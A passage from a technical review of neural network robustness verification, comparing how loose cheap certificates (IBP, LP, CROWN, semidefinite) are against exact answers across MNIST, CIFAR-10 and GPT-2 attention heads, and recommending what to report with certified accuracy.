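The original three-unit example was centred at the origin, so all three units were unstable at every radius and every bound grew in proportion to the radius. For an ordinary image, some units stay on or off until the ball is large enough to make them unstable. Moving the centre to x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives the example this property. The inputs to h₁ and h₂ now lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, and the input to h₃ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

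Up to ε = 0.5, none of these inputs can be negative. Every unit passes its input through unchanged, so

y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = x₁

Linear relaxation preserves this cancellation and gives the exact maximum, 1 + ε. IBP combines the highest values of h₁ and h₂ with the lowest value of h₃, which gives 2(1 + 2ε) − (1 − ε) = 1 + 5ε. IBP's bound is therefore loose as soon as ε exceeds zero, even though there is no unstable unit to approximate.

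Beyond ε = 0.5, h₁ and h₂ are unstable. Their upper lines add up to (1 + 2ε)(x₁ − 1 + 2ε)/(2ε). Subtracting h₃ leaves an expression that is largest at x₁ = 1 + ε, where it equals 0.5 + 2ε. This is the triangle LP's bound at every radius above 0.5, while the exact maximum is still 1 + ε.

| ε | Exact maximum of y | Triangle LP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
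| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |

With a margin of c − y, the input is robust at every radius below c − 1. If c = 1.4, the LP certifies all of these radii, because no unit is unstable yet at the true limit of 0.4. If c = 3, the true limit is 2 but the LP certifies radii only up to 1.25, a radius ratio of 0.625. As c grows, the ratio falls towards 0.5. The LP is therefore tightest on the inputs with the nearest adversarial examples, at least in this network.

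### Why the gap can shrink again

An image counts toward the certificate gap when the test radius is above the largest radius that the verifier certifies for it but below its minimal distortion, beyond which the image is no longer robust. The gap is zero at radius zero, where an interval is a single point and every bound is exact, and at any radius so large that no image is robust. In between, the gap grows only while increasing the radius adds more images than it removes.

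If c is spread evenly between 1 and 4 across images, minimal distortions are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the formulas above give the following gaps.

| ε | Robust | Certified by the LP | LP gap | LP missed share | IBP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 points | 0% | 66.7 points |
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7 points | 25% | 66.7 points |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3 points | 67% | 50.0 points |
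| 2 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3 points | 100% | 33.3 points |
| 2.5 | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7 points | 100% | 16.7 points |

The LP's gap peaks at 41.7 points at ε = 1.75, and IBP's peaks at 80 points at ε = 0.6. After its peak, each method certifies nothing, so the gap shrinks only because fewer images are robust. In this example the LP's missed share never falls, so it measures looseness better than the gap does. The missed share could fall on a real network if the images that stopped being robust were mostly ones the verifier had already missed.

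### Networks retrained for each radius

Two sets of MNIST networks have exact answers for every test image at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues verified the convolutional LP_d-CNN_A, and Salman and colleagues verified LPD-MLP-B. Both sets use Wong and Kolter's bound for training and for the greedy certificates, so the two greedy columns are comparable. The gaps are calculated from the published error rates, and the missed shares are in brackets.

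| Radius | CNN_A: robust accuracy | CNN_A: greedy gap | MLP-B: robust accuracy | MLP-B: greedy gap | MLP-B: optimal-LP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.62% | 1.44 points (1.5%) | 85.55% | 3.87 points (4.5%) | 2.79 points (3.3%) |
| 0.2 | 89.32% | 6.82 points (7.6%) | 63.67% | 5.34 points (8.4%) | 1.17 points (1.8%) |
| 0.3 | 74.21% | 9.24 points (12.5%) | 40.15% | 7.00 points (17.4%) | 0.32 points (0.8%) |
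| 0.4 | 51.02% | 13.51 points (26.5%) | 16.83% | 4.72 points (28.0%) | 0.45 points (2.7%) |

The greedy gap keeps growing on CNN_A but falls on MLP-B between 0.3 and 0.4. It falls because MLP-B has few robust images left, since the network trained for 0.4 misclassifies 67.97% of the images before any perturbation. The certificates on MLP-B don't become tighter. On both architectures, the greedy method misses a larger share of the robust images each time the radius increases, and at 0.4 the two shares are almost the same.

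By contrast, the optimal LP's gap on MLP-B shrinks to 32 images at ε = 0.3. It is 45 images at 0.4, but the difference is too small to establish a rise. Greedy solving causes almost all of the greedy gap at 0.3 and 90% of it at 0.4, and the triangle relaxation causes the rest.

Figures for CNN_A suggest why the triangles loosen the bound so little. As the training radius rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the share of ReLUs that are always on rises from 32% to 91%, while the share of unstable ones rises only from 2.5% to 3.6%. A network whose units are nearly all on is close to linear within the ball, so there is little nonlinearity to approximate. If MLP-B changes in the same way, near-linearity would help explain both its small LP gap and its poor accuracy.

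The triangle relaxation may be looser on CNN_A than on MLP-B. The exact verifier's search visited an average of 1.9 nodes per image at radius 0.1 and 57 at radius 0.4, so the bounds alone settled fewer images at the larger radius. But vulnerable images can also require a long search, and they become more common as the radius grows, so the node counts don't measure looseness alone.

Using PGD in place of the exact answers would make the trend on CNN_A look much steeper. The estimated gaps would be 1.71, 7.96, 12.33 and 23.27 points, the last of which is almost ten points too high. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD succeeds less often on networks trained for larger radii, even on images with the same minimal distortion. So when a PGD-based gap grows with the radius, the cause can be weaker attacks as well as looser certificates.

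### When training ignores the certificate

In both sets of networks, each row changes the training radius as well as the test radius. A larger ball loosens the bounds, but training on Wong and Kolter's bound at that radius also pushes the network to keep its bounds tight there. PGD training has no such effect, so the PGD-trained versions of MLP-B show how the gap changes without it. Salman and colleagues retrained these networks for ε = 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The share of robust images that the optimal LP misses rises from 5–6% to 13–18% and then to 41–54%. The ranges cover every possible answer for the images where the solver timed out, and they don't overlap, so the share rises at each step whatever those answers are. The gap does too, and is between 11.91 and 17.18 points at ε = 0.05.

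IBP training also tightens the bounds more at larger training radii. Mao and colleagues retrained a small CIFAR-10 network many times and found that the effect on certified accuracy depended on the radius. Up to about 0.005, the restrictions needed for high tightness lowered both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. From about 0.01, certified accuracy was higher because the benefit of easier certification outweighed the harm from these restrictions.

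### One network at several radii

Isolating the effect of the test radius requires keeping the weights fixed. Salman and colleagues did this with the normally trained NOR-MLP-B, but the MILP solver often ran out of time, leaving 3.32% of the test images unsettled at ε = 0.02, 28.24% at 0.03 and 40.67% at 0.05 (calculated from their error bounds).

| Radius | Exact robust accuracy | Optimal-LP gap | Missed share |
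|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86.52–89.84% | 12.93–16.25 points | 14.9–18.1% |
| 0.03 | 51.33–79.57% | 17.03–45.27 points | 33.2–56.9% |
| 0.05 | 5.96–46.63% | 3.91–44.58 points | 65.6–95.6% |

The gap grows from radius 0.02 to 0.03. From 0.03 to 0.05, it could rise by up to about 28 points or fall by up to about 41, because timeouts leave the exact values uncertain. The share of robust images that the LP misses rises with the radius despite the timeouts, since its ranges at the three radii do not overlap. That share is at most 18.1% at 0.02 and at least 65.6% at 0.05.

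Chiu and Zhang's tests, described above at one radius per network, cover three radii for each of three fixed networks: NOR-MLP-B and the PGD-trained and LP-trained versions of MLP-B for ε = 0.1. In the next table, the lower limit on the number of robust images is the highest count certified by any verifier, and the upper limit is the number that survived the PGD attack. All rows for a network use the same 1,000 correctly classified images.

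| Network | Test radius | Robust images | Certified by the LP | Missed by the LP | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 898–910 | 686 | 212–224 | 24–25% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 729–775 | 278 | 451–497 | 62–64% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 267–401 | 10 | 257–391 | 96–98% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.10 | 791–831 | 314 | 477–517 | 60–62% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.13 | 673–731 | 46 | 627–685 | 93–94% |
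| ADV-MLP-B | 0.15 | 535–626 | 11 | 524–615 | 98% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.10 | 855–868 | 829 | 26–39 | 3–4% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.13 | 768–791 | 689 | 79–102 | 10–13% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.15 | 672–727 | 545 | 127–182 | 19–25% |

On the first two networks, the number of missed images rises and then falls as the radius grows, as in the three-unit example. This holds even in the least favourable case. On NOR-MLP-B, for example, the LP misses at least 451 images at 0.03 and at most 391 at 0.05. By the largest radius, the LP certifies almost no images on either network, so it misses nearly all the robust ones, and their number can only shrink as the radius grows.

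On LPD-MLP-B, the gap is still growing at a radius of 0.15. When the network was retrained for each radius, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the LP's missed share from 3.3% to 1.8%. With fixed weights, however, raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the missed share from less than 5% to at least 18.9%. Both comparisons use the same architecture, training method and type of verifier, so the tightness gained from training is largely confined to radii close to the one the network was trained for.

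The unstable unit counts for LP_d-CNN_A fit this explanation. On the network trained for ε = 0.1, the count jumps just above that radius. But the separate network trained for ε = 0.2 has only 116 unstable units per image at ε = 0.2, slightly fewer than the first network has at ε = 0.1.

In Chiu and Zhang's results, the number of images CROWN certifies on LPD-MLP-B falls even faster, from 589 at radius 0.10 to 154 at 0.13 and 43 at 0.15. The count at 0.10 is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the greedy method certified 81.68% of all test images on the same network at the same radius. CROWN is usually at least as tight as the greedy method, so the two implementations probably differ, and the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

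### Later loosening with tighter relaxations

The semidefinite method also loosens as the radius grows, but it starts to do so at a larger radius than the LP. On NOR-MLP-B it fails to certify at most 1.3% of the robust images at ε = 0.02, 5.9% at 0.03 and 33.4% at 0.05. These upper bounds were computed by counting every image that survived PGD as robust, so the true shares may be much lower, especially at 0.05. On ADV-MLP-B the method is certainly loose, because α,β-CROWN proved 41 more images robust than the semidefinite method at ε = 0.13 and 51 more at 0.15.

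Chiu and Zhang argue that a relaxation has to be tight only while the true margin is positive, because there is nothing to certify once it reaches zero. They plotted the average lower bound on the margin against the radius for the first ten correctly classified images and all nine wrong classes. Their semidefinite bounds stayed close to the PGD values until the PGD values reached zero. In the three-unit example, the LP also meets this condition for the margin with c = 1.4, since it loosens only after the input has stopped being robust. However, an average over ten images can hide individual failures, and the counts for 1,000 images show that some remain.

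### Training for a different ball

Tightness gained from training may also not carry over to another kind of perturbation. Chiu and Zhang tested LPD-MLP-B, which was trained for l-infinity perturbations, at an l2 radius of 1.0. Their semidefinite method proved 730 images robust, 755 survived PGD, and the LP certified 411. The LP missed 44% to 46% of the robust images. In the l-infinity tests at radii of 0.13 and 0.15, where a similar number of images survived PGD, it missed between 10% and 25%. Some of the difference may come from the LP itself, since bounds that treat values separately fit an l2 ball poorly.

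Researchers can also choose a training radius larger than the test radius, as Gowal and colleagues did with their IBP-trained networks. This makes published gaps harder to compare. Tjeng and colleagues' Adv-MLP_B and Salman and colleagues' ADV-MLP-B are both PGD-trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers, tested at ε = 0.1. The missed share is 6.3% on the first and at least 41% on the second. The certificates for the first came from a dual method that can't be tighter than the optimal LP used on the second, so a better verifier doesn't explain the difference. But Tjeng and colleagues trained their network at ε = 0.15 and penalised the absolute size of its first-layer weights, while Salman and colleagues trained theirs at the test radius. The hidden layers also have 200 units each in the first network and 100 in the second. Any of these differences could have contributed, and the published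 results don't separate their effects.

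## Trusting cheap certificates on larger networks

Exact verifiers rarely finish on networks with millions of parameters, so the certificate gap there is usually unknown. The gap doesn't affect a proof that one input is robust, but it matters when someone bases a decision on a failed certificate or compares two models.

### When a certificate succeeds

A successful certificate is a proof on a network of any size. The gap counts the robust inputs that the verifier failed to certify, which don't invalidate the proofs it found. Certificates that bound an error instead of giving a verdict are also proofs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* studies a network that decodes images sent by radio, and certifies a reconstruction error of at most 0.128 for a given range of channel disturbances. The worst error in tests on radio hardware was 0.082. Nobody knows the exact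 worst case, but the 0.128 bound is valid without it.

A proof is reliable only if the program that produced it is correct, and some tools don't aim for a proof. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs and declares a property proven if the range it finds contains no violation. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the tool's own description of these results as high-confidence but unsound. Another entry, ACT, includes a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values with the computed bounds, which also works on large networks. A value outside its bounds exposes an error in the verifier, though passing the check doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

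Certificates from a numerical solver need particular care. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, ran 60,154 semidefinite programs that should each give an upper bound. In 230 cases, the solver's answer was below a value that the function actually reaches, by up to 0.00066. Ataei fixes this by recomputing the bound from the solver's dual solution, using a formula that is valid even if that solution is inaccurate, and adding an allowance for rounding. The safe bound is nearly as tight, typically only 0.0000002 above the solver's own figure in the main experiments.

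### When a certificate fails

When a verifier fails to certify an input, either the input is vulnerable or it is robust but the verifier couldn't prove it. The ratio of the two varies greatly between networks, as four of the networks with exact or nearly exact answers show. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates and cover only correctly classified images.

| Network and radius | Certificate | Undecided images | Share of them that are robust |
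|---|---|---|---|
| LPD-MLP-B, MNIST, 0.3 | optimal LP | 2,095 | 1.5% |
| LP_d-RES, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LP-based | 559 | 16–22% |
| Adv-MLP_B, MNIST, 0.1 | best earlier method | 1,139 | 50% |
| ADV-MLP-B, MNIST, 0.1 | optimal LP | 5,826 | 47–78% |

An undecided image almost certainly has an adversarial example on the first network, but on the last it may well be more likely to be robust than not. Someone with a new network and a failed certificate can't tell which case applies, so the sensible next step is to run an attack and, if it finds no adversarial example, a stronger verifier.

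### When certificates rank two models

Certified accuracy is a common way to compare models, and a loose certificate can badly distort the comparison. For the PGD-trained and LP-trained versions of MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the optimal LP gives certified errors of 61.59% and 17.24%, a difference of 44.35 percentage points. The exact verifier found an error of 14.45% for the LP-trained network and between 16.25% and 34.37% for the PGD-trained one, so the true difference is between 1.80 and 19.92 points. The LP ranks the two networks correctly but overstates the difference by a factor of at least 2.2, and possibly of almost 25.

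Two models' order is settled when their intervals don't overlap. Let L be the share of images that some sound verifier has proved robust and U the share on which no attack or verifier has found an adversarial example. Then model A is more robust than model B on the test set if

L_A > U_B

and the difference between them lies between L_A − U_B and U_A − L_B. In the example, U for the PGD-trained network is 83.75%. The LP proves only 82.76% of the images robust on the LP-trained network, so with LP certificates alone the order would still be open. The exact figure of 85.55% settles it. Even the smallest possible lead, 1.80 points, is about three and a half standard errors for two independent samples of 10,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain the order.

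A tighter certificate would have come much closer to the true difference in robustness between the networks. In Chiu and Zhang's tests on the first 1,000 images that each network classifies correctly, the LP certified 515 more images on the LP-trained network than on the PGD-trained one. Their semidefinite method certified 64 more, and the true difference in the number of robust images was between 24 and 77.

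Two certificates can also rank the same networks differently. On the two networks of Raghunathan and colleagues, the LP's upper bound on error is 73 points lower for the LP-trained network, while the semidefinite certificate's bound is 58 points lower for the SDP-trained one. With the PGD error as the lower bound and the better certificate for each network as the upper bound, the true error is 15–35% for the SDP-trained network and 22–26% for the LP-trained one. These intervals overlap, so it remains unknown which network is more robust.

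Maleki and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by running several verifiers in turn, as in their MNIST test described above, and call the result model-agnostic. This is fairer than using a single certificate, but it still favours networks whose training matches one of the verifiers over PGD-trained networks, whose training matches none of them.

### What can stand in for the exact answer

The same interval limits the gap of a cheap verifier. If the verifier certifies a share C of the images, then

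L − C ≤ certificate gap ≤ U − C

where L includes the cheap verifier's own proofs. Attacks lower U. They can show that the gap is small, if hardly any uncertified image survives, but they can't show that there is a gap, because the survivors may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Branch and bound with a time limit raises L, and each new proof is a robust image that the cheap verifier missed. It also finds some adversarial examples, but the images on which it runs out of time give no information either way.

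Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) show in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that a long run of branch and bound can be far from exact, even when extra time brings few new proofs. They tested six networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. Five are fully connected MNIST networks, labelled by the number of layers and the units per layer. The sixth, CNN-B-Adv, is a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with more than 2 million parameters. They don't name the norm, but they treat interval arithmetic as exact on the first layer, which is true for a box, so the perturbation set is almost certainly the l-infinity ball.

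Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then turns to the images still undecided. It bounds the units layer by layer with small MILPs, each with binary variables for only a few ReLUs, while the others keep their triangles. To choose those few, it first solves the LP and checks how far each ReLU's output in the LP's solution is from the true output for the same input. For a ReLU in the layer just before the target, the score is

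weight × (output in the LP − true ReLU output)

In the three-unit example, the LP's solution has h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0 at an input where the real outputs are all 0. So h₁ and h₂ score 1 and h₃ scores 0, and h₁ and h₂ are the two units the verifier has to split to reach the true maximum. Liao and colleagues prove that a unit's score is always at least as large as the improvement in the bound from making that one ReLU exact. On CNN-B-Adv, their selection matched the accuracy of an older rule with about a sixth as many binary variables.

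The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. The Hybrid MILP counts are calculated from the share of images left undecided.

| Network and radius | ReLUs | Survive attack | α,β-CROWN, 10 s | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Hybrid MILP | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100, 0.026 | 500 | 90 | 33 | 40 | 77 | 13 |
| MNIST 5×200, 0.015 | 1,000 | 96 | 46 | 50 | 88 | 8 |
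| MNIST 8×100, 0.026 | 800 | 86 | 23 | 28 | 71 | 15 |
| MNIST 8×200, 0.015 | 1,600 | 91 | 35 | 37 | 83 | 8 |
| MNIST 6×500, 0.035 | 3,000 | 94 | 41 | 44 | 84 | 10 |
| CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 16,634 | 62 | 34 | 42 | 51 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8/255 | 107,496 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

With 200 times as long to run, α,β-CROWN proved only two to eight more images robust on each of the six hard networks. Hybrid MILP then proved another 9 to 46 robust, in an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. The extra time helped α,β-CROWN little because of how it searches, not because few robust images remained. Liao and colleagues explain that the number of branches a verifier can process grows linearly with time, while the number it needs to process can grow exponentially. A full MILP did no better on the 500-ReLU network, where it proved 40 images robust with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

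α,β-CROWN can do better than these columns suggest. A refined version, which computes very tight bounds for the early units with a full MILP, matched Hybrid MILP on the 500-ReLU network but could not handle the two largest of the six. The last row of the table is very probably LP_d-RES, to judge by its size and training. On these 100 images its gap is zero, although it has over 200 times as many ReLUs as the hardest-to-verify MNIST networks have at the small end.

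For CNN-B-Adv, Liao and colleagues also quote published results for two incomplete methods on a slightly easier set of images, where 65% survived an attack. The multi-neuron method PRIMA certified 38% and the semidefinite method SDP-FO certified 32.8%, while GCP-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, certified 48.5%. By the formula above, PRIMA missed between 22% and 42% of the robust images, and SDP-FO between 32% and 50%. Although these estimated ranges are wide, they rule out a small missed share on a network of realistic size.

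### Subsamples and settled images

When exact verification is slow but possible, researchers can run it on a random subsample. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gap, but with a larger sampling error. If an incomplete verifier certifies all 100 robust images in a random sample, it could still fail to certify up to 3% of all robust images (at 95% confidence).

The estimate is unbiased only if the exact verifier settles every image in the sample. Leaving out the timeouts makes cheap certificates look too good, because the images that a verifier settles quickly tend to be the ones that cheap bounds can also prove. On the 500-ReLU network, the 10-second run of α,β-CROWN missed 7 of the 40 images that the 2,000-second run proved robust, so treating the longer run as exact gives a miss rate of 17.5%. But Hybrid MILP proved 77 images robust, which means the 10-second run missed between 57% and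 63% of the robust images.

### Surveys of complete verifiers

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, give a broader picture of how often complete verifiers finish. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 networks from the verification literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Each verifier had an hour per image, for 100 images per network, with perturbations in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.012. The table shows the combined results of the three GPU verifiers on the ReLU networks without max pooling.

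| Dataset | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,180 | 128 | 192 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 | 2,500 |

The unsolved shares are similar, at 7.7% and 5.4%, but the largest possible gap for an incomplete verifier is very different. On CIFAR-10, at most 238 of the properties hold, so even a verifier that certified nothing would have a gap of no more than 9.5 points, though its missed share would be 100%. On MNIST, at least 87% of the properties hold, so the gap could be very large. König and colleagues did not run any incomplete verifier by itself, so their results only bound the gap.

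The number of cases settled also depends heavily on the choice of complete verifier. On the same MNIST networks, each of the five CPU verifiers settled between 358 and 1,799 of the 2,500 cases, and together they settled 1,913. Neurify settled fewer than half as many cases as the best tool, but it solved the most cases that no other CPU tool could solve. A study that uses branch and bound in place of exact answers will therefore get a narrower interval by combining several tools. Max pooling made verification much harder, and the GPU verifiers settled only 128 of 400 cases on the MNIST networks that use it.

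The 2026 competition covers larger networks, including CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and the image classifier VGG16 with 138 million, though only 18 of the competition's more than 3,600 instances use VGG16. The perturbation set varies by benchmark. For many image classifiers it is a box around an image, but the benchmarks also include a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. α,β-CROWN came first, and SuperSimple, which does not use branch and bound, came ninth out of thirteen.

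If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, SuperSimple missed at least 73% of the properties that hold, based on the main-track totals given earlier (1,982 proofs for α,β-CROWN and 544 for SuperSimple). That share reflects the competition's choice of cases more than the looseness of linear relaxation, because some benchmarks leave out cases that CROWN could prove. Each benchmark also normally has a total time budget of six hours, which discourages very hard cases. Liao and colleagues complain that earlier competitions focused on cases that branch and bound can solve within tens of seconds. Because the selection leaves out both the easiest and the hardest images, the missed share on an ordinary test set could be much lower or higher.

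### Exact answers for part of a transformer

For some networks, researchers can compute exact answers for only part of the network. Ataei did this for GPT-2 small, an early language model. It is a transformer, a network that represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each a list of numbers. Its attention heads let each token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. A head scores each of these tokens by comparing its key with the query of the token collecting the information. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of values computed from the tokens.

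Ataei tested all 144 heads on five short prompts. Each token that a head reads could move anywhere in a Euclidean ball around its normalised value, with a radius equal to a fixed fraction of the token's own length. Ataei bounded the head's output along its unperturbed direction. If the query stays fixed, the exact worst case can be computed. If the query moves too, the problem is NP-hard for boxes. The experiments with balls used the best value a search found in this case, so the gaps in the last two rows may be slightly overstated.

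The table shows the median excess of each bound over the worst case, divided by the full range over which the output can move.

| Query | Relative radius | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.002 | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| fixed | 0.02 | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| moving | 0.001 | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| moving | 0.01 | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

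IBP's bounds are too loose to be useful at any radius. CROWN is nearly exact for very small perturbations with a fixed query, because the head is then almost linear and CROWN follows the linear part. With a moving query and a radius of 1%, its excess is more than twice the output's full range. Ataei's certificate, which uses a semidefinite relaxation of the whole head, was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 cases, but it took a median of 10 to 22 seconds, against about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. Optimising α-CROWN's slopes for 500 steps instead of 20 hardly helped, changing its typical gap relative to Ataei's certificate by less than 0.1%.

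The cause is the same as for the l2 ball in SDP-CROWN. A method that bounds one operation at a time treats every operation as if it could reach its worst case simultaneously, although no single perturbation produces all of these worst cases. For example, GPT-2's normalisation step computes the variance of 768 numbers. If these numbers can move within a ball, bounding each square separately overstates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767.

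These measurements involve no verdict, so they give margin gaps, not certificate gaps. Multiplying one head's looseness by the number of heads also wouldn't give the looseness of the whole model, because errors interact between layers. Another experiment suggests that depth matters a great deal. Ataei took a whole block of GPT-2 (attention followed by a small ordinary network), perturbed one token, and subtracted the linear part of the block's effect. The theory predicted that bounds of this kind on the remainder would be too large by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bounds exceeded that prediction by a further factor of 1.26 to 2.34. In a single head at small radii, the linear part hides most of this looseness, but a certificate through several blocks must also bound the remainders.

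### Can a gap carry over from a small network?

Suppose a verifier misses 2% of the robust images on a small network with exact answers. The case for expecting a similar figure on a larger network is strongest when both had the same kind of training, at a radius close to the test radius, and have a similar share of unstable ReLUs, because linear relaxation and the triangle LP lose precision only at unstable units, whatever the network's size. The LP-trained networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified fit this argument. Three of them, ranging from 4,804 to 107,496 ReLUs, had at most 2.5% unstable units, and the shares of robust images missed were 1.5%, 1.8% and 4–5%.

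But the number of unstable units matters as well as their share. The middle network of the three has a smaller share than the first, 0.6% against 2.5%, but 2.6 times as many unstable units, and its missed share is no lower. Depth is also a problem because bounds loosen from layer to layer. It makes the share harder to measure too, since researchers have to count a large network's unstable units using bounds that take little compute, and these overstate the number. The argument is also of little use for transformers, because their attention heads have no ReLUs to count.

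The training method alone doesn't reliably predict the missed share. The two PGD-trained MNIST networks compared above had missed shares of 6.3% and at least 41% at the same test radius. The first figure would have been a severe underestimate for CNN-B-Adv, where even PRIMA, which is designed to be tighter than the triangle relaxation, missed at least 22%.

The most serious objection is that the networks with exact answers are not a fair sample. Branch and bound uses a relaxation to discard cases, so the search takes longer when the relaxation is loose. Exact verifiers therefore finish most often on networks where cheap certificates also do well. At ε = 0.1, for example, MILP settled every image on the LP-trained version of MLP-B, where the optimal LP's gap is small, but left 18% unsettled on the PGD-trained version, where the gap is large. Excluding networks that lack exact answers, like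 the PGD-trained one, would make the typical gap look far smaller than it is.

A gap measured on a small network is therefore best treated as a guess to test on the larger one. Attacks and branch and bound give an interval for the larger network's gap, and a guess outside that interval is wrong. If the interval is too wide to test the guess, training networks of increasing size with the same method can show whether the gap is stable across the sizes for which exact answers are available. Extending the result to larger networks is still an assumption, but it is much safer for networks trained on the certificate's own bound than for networks trained normally or on attacks.

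### What to report with certified accuracy

α,β-CROWN certified 34% of the first 100 test images for CNN-B-Adv in ten seconds. That figure alone does not show whether the network or the verifier is weak, but a few more numbers help. The network classifies 78 of the 100 images correctly, an attack at ε = 2/255 breaks 16 of these, Hybrid MILP proves 51 robust, and 11 remain undecided. The ten-second certificate therefore missed between 17 and 28 robust images.

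So a report of certified accuracy should give three counts for the correctly classified images: proved robust, shown vulnerable and undecided. It also needs:

- the norm, the radius, any limits on pixel values, and how many images the test used and how the researchers chose them;
- the verifier and its version, its source of bounds for the hidden units, its numerical precision, the time limit and the hardware;
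- the attack, with its number of steps and restarts;
- the training method and training radius, the share of unstable units with the bounds used to count them, and whether the researchers tuned any settings on the test images.

When the report compares models, it should give both intervals and state whether they overlap. Publishing the results for each image, as König and colleagues did, is also worthwhile because it lets other researchers combine proofs from different verifiers, as with SDP_d-MLP_A.
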